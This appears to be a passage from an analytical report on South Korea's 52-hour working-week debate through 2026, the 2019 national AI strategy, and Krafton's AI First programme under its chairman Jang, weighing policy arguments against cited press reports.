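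Yeo's argument compares policies and adds an observation about American firms, but it does not measure what the extra hours produce. It also helps Jang's case more than Yeo may have intended, because the engineers in the example do work long hours. A South Korean engineer with equally generous options would still run into the limit on working hours, so options and exemptions could work together. Yeo does show that an exemption alone gives employees no reason to use it well. Employers who want staff to be as devoted as founders should probably offer them something like a founder's share.

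### From Yoon's plan to the 2026 bills

Moon's successor, Yoon, tried to loosen the limit for everyone. In March 2023 his government proposed letting employees work more than 52 hours in some weeks and argued that this would encourage people to start families (Fortune, 2023). The plan, which critics called the 69-hour week, did not become law.

That January, start-ups had asked for a narrower change, a "white-collar exemption" like the American one, which frees certain professionals, managers and high earners from limits on hours. The Asia Business Daily noted that Japan had introduced a version in 2019 for specialists earning at least 10.75 million yen a year. A high salary threshold partly addresses the worry about bargaining power, since well-paid specialists can more easily find another job, but it would help start-ups less because many of them cannot pay such salaries.

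In 2024, Krafton's chief executive, Kim Chang-han, testified on working hours at the National Assembly. The vice labour minister, Kim Min-seok, was receptive. According to The Asia Business Daily, the vice minister said that many people in earlier surveys wanted employers and staff to settle hours by agreement, and questioned whether a law from 1953 should stay unchanged after 70 years.

In August 2026 the same disagreement arose in President Lee Jae-myung's cabinet. Lee had campaigned for a shorter working week, but his government was also drafting a law on special industrial zones, and officials were considering exempting researchers and highly paid specialists from the limit on working hours. One of the zones was a chip cluster in the south-western Honam region, where Samsung Electronics and SK hynix planned to invest 800 trillion won.

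The industry minister, Kim Jung-gwan, argued on 6 August that rules should not stand in the way of people who want to work, and that chip companies, other research-heavy businesses and start-ups all needed change. He repeated a story he had heard about an IT company in Chongqing that proposed "996" hours, meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. In his account, the staff objected because they feared the company would become less competitive, and their day then grew to midnight. The story is hearsay, and it better illustrates the other side's case, since people who work longer because they fear for their jobs are not obviously choosing freely. The politician Cho Kuk called the minister's idea dehumanising and pointed out that 996 is illegal in China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jokook Jo Criticizes Minister for Praising China's 996 Work System*.

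The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, had already answered on 5 August. He said chip companies were making enormous profits under the limit on working hours, and that foreign rivals would have overtaken them if it were such a handicap. 권 reported that there had been only four applications for special extensions, and none from SK hynix. Profits are a poor test of the limit's effect because they depend heavily on the world price of chips. The small number of applications weakens the employers' case more. Perhaps companies don't apply because the procedure is too tiresome, but then the obvious remedy is to simplify it. The Asia Business Daily reported that Lee urged the two ministers to debate the matter.

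Others soon joined in, and the Korean semiconductor engineers' society made the argument closest to Jang's. Its president, Choi Ki-young, had been Moon's science minister when the 2019 recommendations came out. The society said that researchers may work more than 52 hours a week when absorbed in a problem and need fewer than 40 at other times, so managers should judge results. It added, in 박 (2026), *반도체공학회 "연구개발직 주52시간 개선 필요"*, that companies would need to pay these researchers fairly and give more attention to their health. The claim that researchers work in bursts fills the gap in Jang's reasoning, but on its face it supports averaging hours over a longer period more than removing the limit.

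Lee Dong-geun, vice-chairman of the employers' federation, wanted an exemption from the 52-hour week only for chip researchers in Honam who volunteered, fewer than 0.1% of all workers, according to 이데일리's *호남 반도체 R&D 인력만이라도 주52시간 규제 풀자* (2026). Abuse is easier to police in such a small group, but it is also harder to believe that the country's position against China depends on so few people. Unions could reasonably expect the federation to ask for a larger group later.

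Lee Sang-heon, chief economist of the International Labour Organization, gave the fullest reply, reported in *韓國擬放寬52小時工時制 學者：過時勞動觀非發展解方* (吳, 2026). He argued that labour law exists because choices that suit a person in the short run can together do lasting harm to everyone's health and safety. He thought investors cared more about electricity, water, land and skilled staff than about working hours, and noted that special zones such as Shanghai's mostly attract them with tax breaks and quick permits. He wanted the government to make the existing flexible arrangements easier to use, a concession to employers, who have long said that these arrangements are clumsy.

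The ruling party, undecided about the exemption, filed a bill for the zones that included it on 20 October and planned to file another without it the next day. *노동계 반발에 '주52시간' 두 갈래 입법…사실상 '특례 적용' 가닥* (뉴스토마토, 2026) reported that unions demanded the immediate withdrawal of the first bill, while observers expected the exemption to survive. *산업장관 '노동특례, 첨단 R&D 인력에 한정…장시간 노동 요구 아냐* (송, 2026) reported that by 26 November the industry minister was telling a parliamentary committee that the exemption would cover only advanced research staff and was not a demand for long hours. In August he had also wanted change for start-ups.

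## AI strategy for the country and for Krafton

Three days after Jang presented the 2019 recommendations, President Moon told a conference of AI developers that South Korea would have a national AI strategy by the end of the year. The cabinet finalized the National Strategy for AI on 17 December 2019. The evidence suggests that Jang played a smaller part in the strategy than his position as the president's best-known outside adviser on technology would imply.

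### Who wrote the national strategy

Ministries had been producing AI plans for a year and a half. The government issued an AI research strategy in May 2018, followed a month later by the data industry strategy, which Jang's committee approved. In January 2019 the ministries jointly published a five-year plan for both fields, *데이터·AI경제 활성화 계획* (관계부처 합동, 2019). They rated South Korea's AI technology at 78 against 100 for the United States, and put its data trade at about one four-hundredth of the American level. They promised 100 data centres to collect information, ten platforms for exchanging it, and 1,640 vouchers a year to help small firms buy or process it.

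Work on the national strategy began in June 2019, four months before the committee's recommendations. According to the drafting history in the South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the science ministry consulted about 150 outside experts on 13 occasions. NCSoft was the only game company listed among the participants. From September, the office of the president's science adviser led talks with three ministries on education, jobs and competitiveness, and 19 ministries and agencies eventually worked with the science ministry on the text. Neither Jang nor his committee appears in this history.

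The committee may still have had some influence. The science adviser was the committee's link to the presidential office, so its ideas could easily have reached those talks, and drafts of the recommendations may have circulated before October. But the ministries and the committee were hearing many of the same complaints from technology companies, which would explain most of the overlap.

### What the ministries took up and what they left out

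The table sets the committee's main proposals beside what the ministries wrote two months later.

| Subject | Committee, October 2019 | Ministries, December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Stop applying the 52-hour limit uniformly | No task on working hours |
| Universities | More freedom over finances and decisions | Permission to open or enlarge AI departments; AI professors may also hold company jobs |
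| Role of the state | Support private innovators and stop directing them | Companies lead and the state supports them, through 100 tasks for ministries |
| People who lose out | Better social protection | Wider employment insurance, an allowance for poor jobseekers, more retraining |

The ministries left out Jang's proposal on working hours, the one he had argued for hardest. The labour ministry's share of the 100 tasks covered insurance, benefits and training. This is unsurprising, since few ministers would have used an AI plan to reopen one of the president's own policies.

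The two sides were closer on universities, but the ministries relaxed the rules mainly for AI, a subject they had already chosen. For example, they let universities use vacant student places for AI courses. A university that thought the country would soon need more statisticians or nurses gained little.

The ministries did more for people who lose their jobs. They planned to pay poor jobseekers 500,000 won a month for six months and to extend employment insurance to artists and some of the self-employed. These plans match the committee's call for better protection, but a government with Moon's priorities would probably have made them anyway, and unemployment benefits had already begun to rise.

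### Targets for 2030

The ministries described the state as a "supporter" of private companies. As in their 2017 plan, they then set many numerical targets:

| Measure | 2019 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology, with the United States at 100 | 81.6 | 95 |
| World rank for digital competitiveness | 10th | 3rd |
| World rank for regulatory environment | 26th | Top 5 |
| AI specialists trained each year | 300 | 10,000 |
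| Kinds of data available on the new platforms | 1,500 | 45,000 |

The technology target was less ambitious than it looks. The same state institute had rated South Korea at 78 for 2017 and 81.6 for 2018, a gain of nearly four points in one year, and the ministries were asking for about 13 points in twelve years. The last few points are presumably harder to gain because the leader keeps improving. World rankings make poor targets because a country can improve its laws and still fall if others improve theirs faster.

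The spending plans also involved choosing industries. The government set aside 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in 2020, about 50% more than in 2019. It planned to spend another trillion won over ten years on AI chips, including a type that processes data inside the memory to avoid moving it back and forth. Choosing industries went against Jang's view of the state, but with AI chips, officials were at least building on the lead that the country's companies already had in memory chips.

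Moon and Jang largely agreed on regulation. Moon promised to "approve first, regulate later". He wanted to replace laws that let companies do only what is listed with laws that let them do anything not specifically prohibited. The second kind suits AI because nobody can list services that do not exist yet.

But this approach still depends on lawmakers. By November 2019 the government had given 40 digital services temporary exemptions from existing rules, and 30 of them needed a change in the law or a regulation to continue. A list of prohibitions would not have saved Tada either, because the National Assembly could have added its service to the list. In December 2020, ten months after Jang left, the ministries drew up 30 legal changes for AI in *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020).

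### Ethics and emergency stops

The strategy left most decisions on ethics and safety for later. The ministries promised to set ethical standards in 2020, consistent with the OECD's May 2019 principles, and to offer ethics courses for developers and the public from 2021. They also planned a system to check that AI products were safe and reliable, and research into detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people.

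The most concrete safety proposal was for "kill switches". A planned framework law would require minimum protective measures, including a way to stop an AI system in an emergency, and a task force would consider criminal penalties. An emergency stop is sensible for a factory robot or a driverless bus, which an operator can watch and halt. It is much harder to apply to software that runs in thousands of copies, or to a credit-scoring system whose mistakes are discovered months later.

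Other parts of the strategy needed such standards sooner. The government planned to let companies use the justice ministry's 90 million items of facial data, in a secure space, to develop a system for identifying and tracking people at airports. That project was due to start in 2019, a year before the ethical standards were due. The defence ministry was to build an AI platform for all the armed forces and a system to help commanders make decisions. None of the four tasks on ethics and misuse dealt with military AI.

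### The committee's new role

The government also decided to turn Jang's committee into a national AI committee. It would coordinate ministries, help them write follow-up plans, check their progress and track the money. It would also hold hackathons on the rules for particular industries. The hackathons are the clearest trace of Jang's committee in the strategy, because the ministries kept the negotiating method it had developed under him.

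Jang had little chance to use the new powers because he left less than two months after the cabinet's decision. The change was also smaller than it seemed, because the president would chair the main strategy meetings, where ministers would present their own plans. The committee would therefore still have to persuade ministries that did not report to it.

*대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) is the current plan and runs from 2026 to 2028. It comes from the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), which was launched in September 2025. The plan aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by building up the AI industry, spreading AI through the economy and government, and sharing the benefits widely. Its twelve areas include computing infrastructure, regulation and defence.

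### AI First

Since then, Jang's views on AI have mattered mainly through Krafton, where he chairs the board and Kim Chang-han runs the company. Kim has made most of the public statements on Krafton's AI plans.

Kim announced AI First on 23 October 2025. According to The Express Tribune's *PUBG developer Krafton announces plans to become an AI-first company* (2025), the plan was to automate routine work with AI systems that can set goals and carry out complex tasks. Employees would focus on creative work and difficult problems. KoreaGameDesk put the cost at $69.7 million for a cluster of graphics chips, which train and run AI models, plus $20.8 million a year to teach staff to use AI. Krafton aimed to finish the change by late 2026.

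In January 2026 Krafton said the cluster would have 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips and start operating in the first half of the year, according to Sports Kyunghyang's *Krafton to develop 26 new titles for the 'post-PUBG' era*.

Although Krafton is automating work, the number of people it hired more than doubled in two years, 김세현 reported in *채용 늘린 크래프톤···'포스트 배그' 개발 속도낸다* (2026). Its labour costs in the first quarter of 2026 were 276.1 billion won, up 86% on a year earlier, while revenue rose 57%, according to *Krafton* (2026), Inven Global's summary of the company's earnings call.

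These figures are evidence against the idea that Krafton is replacing its workforce wholesale, but they are weak evidence about the effects of AI First. The two-year period began well before Kim's announcement, so the total could hide a slowdown after October 2025. It also excludes departures. Labour costs can rise because of bonuses or acquisitions, and Krafton's were 2.8% lower than in the previous quarter. A company can also hire AI researchers and game directors while needing fewer testers or translators.

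### Robots, cars and a defence company

In January 2026 Krafton said it would explore robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines in the real world, as a further use for its game technology. The connection is plausible because a game character, like a robot, has to find its way around obstacles and react to people. But a game character that walks into a wall does no damage, so success in games is only modest evidence that the technology will work in a factory.

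Kangwook Lee, Krafton's chief AI officer, oversees its research on games and its early work on robots. The gaming site FinalBoss questioned in *Krafton just made AI a boardroom priority* whether one person could serve both without clear measures of success, since better game characters and a robotics business are very different investments.

Krafton is also building its own AI models. In April 2026 it released Raon, a family of four models that it planned to adapt to individual games, Digital Today reported. That spring Krafton announced a joint venture in self-driving services with Socar, the company behind the Tada vans that Jang had apologised for failing to save.

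By July, Kim wanted outside investors to help pay for language models and "world models", which predict how a scene will change when someone acts in it. He made the appeal after the company's best first half ever, according to An (2026) in *KRAFTON, Which Posted Its Best First-Half Results Ever, "Seeks External Investment for AI"*. Krafton could evidently afford a good deal of AI research, but perhaps not as much as Kim wanted.

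On 7 June 2026 Jang met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a *PUBG* fan event in a Seoul internet café, and executives of Krafton and Nvidia discussed closer cooperation on AI and robotics, as 문영수 (2026) reported in *장병규 크래프톤 의장, 젠슨 황과 회동*. The two companies were already working together on PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that talks with the player, shares items and adapts to the fighting.

The work with Hanwha Aerospace raises harder ethical questions. Hanwha makes artillery and rocket launchers as well as aircraft engines, and 김세현 listed the partnership among the AI businesses that Krafton was starting in earnest by mid-2026. Navigation software could be used in a rescue robot or a weapon. The partnership alone does not show that Krafton is developing weapons, but employees who joined a game studio could reasonably want to know how their code will be used and whether they may refuse to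 work on it.

### Does Krafton practise what Jang recommended?

Krafton's AI strategy resembles the national one in several ways. Jang wanted private companies to choose technologies and bear the consequences, and Krafton is spending about 100 billion won on chips that may not pay off. The national strategy also gave companies a duty to retrain their staff. If Krafton keeps to its plan, its spending on AI training for staff will exceed the cost of the chips in a little over three years.

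AI First fits less easily with Jang's case for longer hours. If AI takes over the routine work of a company's most capable people, they can spend more of the same 52 hours on work that only they can do. Each of those hours is then worth more to the employer, who loses more when hours are limited. But that is also a reason to pay these people more, and it doesn't make a 70-hour week less tiring.

The most awkward case is Krafton's treatment of Unknown Worlds, its American studio that makes the *Subnautica* games. When Krafton bought the studio, the deal included a possible bonus of $250 million. Kim later consulted ChatGPT while looking for a way to avoid paying it, as Gioino (2026) reported in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying*. Krafton removed the studio's chief executive, and a Delaware court ordered it to reinstate him. By the spring, Kim said cooperation with the studio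 was smooth.

This was Kim's decision, and nothing in Gioino's account connects Jang to it. But it bears on Jang's policy, because his case for judging talented people by results depends on employers paying for those results. If developers think a company will try to avoid paying a large bonus, they have less reason to give up the protection of fixed hours in return for one.

### The case of workers and players

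Employees have reasons to object to AI First even if nobody loses a job. Junior staff often learn by doing the routine work that Kim wants to automate, such as testing a level or drawing minor objects, and a studio that hands all of it to AI may be short of experienced people in ten years. Employees also have little say over whether the company uses the time saved to let them go home earlier or to have them finish more games. FinalBoss summed up the developers' worry as whether AI improves a game or takes their work away.

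Kim's side also has a good argument, because few people became game designers to do paperwork, and a studio that spends less on routine work can afford to try more ideas. The $20.8 million a year for training suggests that Krafton wants at least some of its current staff to make the change. Whether they benefit will depend on what happens to pay, hours and entry-level jobs, which the hiring total does not measure.

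Players mainly care whether the games get better. FinalBoss expected them to welcome better computer-controlled opponents and to resent any sign that AI was being used to cut content. In July 2026 성준식, who heads Krafton's AI research for games, said that players dislike bots that play too well (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*). His team was therefore developing PUBG Ally at several levels, from a bot that fills an empty place to one as good as a person. The team also uses AI to catch cheats, which most honest players would probably support.

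### What Jang has said himself

Jang's recent statements are much more general than Kim's. According to *장병규 크래프톤 의장 "펍지 다음은 AI·IP 확장"* (정승원, 2026), he told *The Wall Street Journal* in a September 2026 interview that the company's sources of growth after *PUBG* were AI and intellectual property (games and characters that Krafton can develop into new products). In his October keynote to young founders, he said Krafton was starting new AI businesses besides games and physical AI, and presented this as a way of leaving familiar territory.

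In the same talk, Jang stressed the importance of respecting creators' originality and building on it. Artists who worry about AI could hold him to that. It would be a good principle for deciding which work Krafton automates, but he did not apply it to AI in 곽's report of the speech.

That report also contains nothing on AI safety, misuse, military use or the risk of losing control of AI systems. A motivational talk at a start-up competition is an unlikely place to raise those subjects, so their absence does not show that Jang has no view on them.
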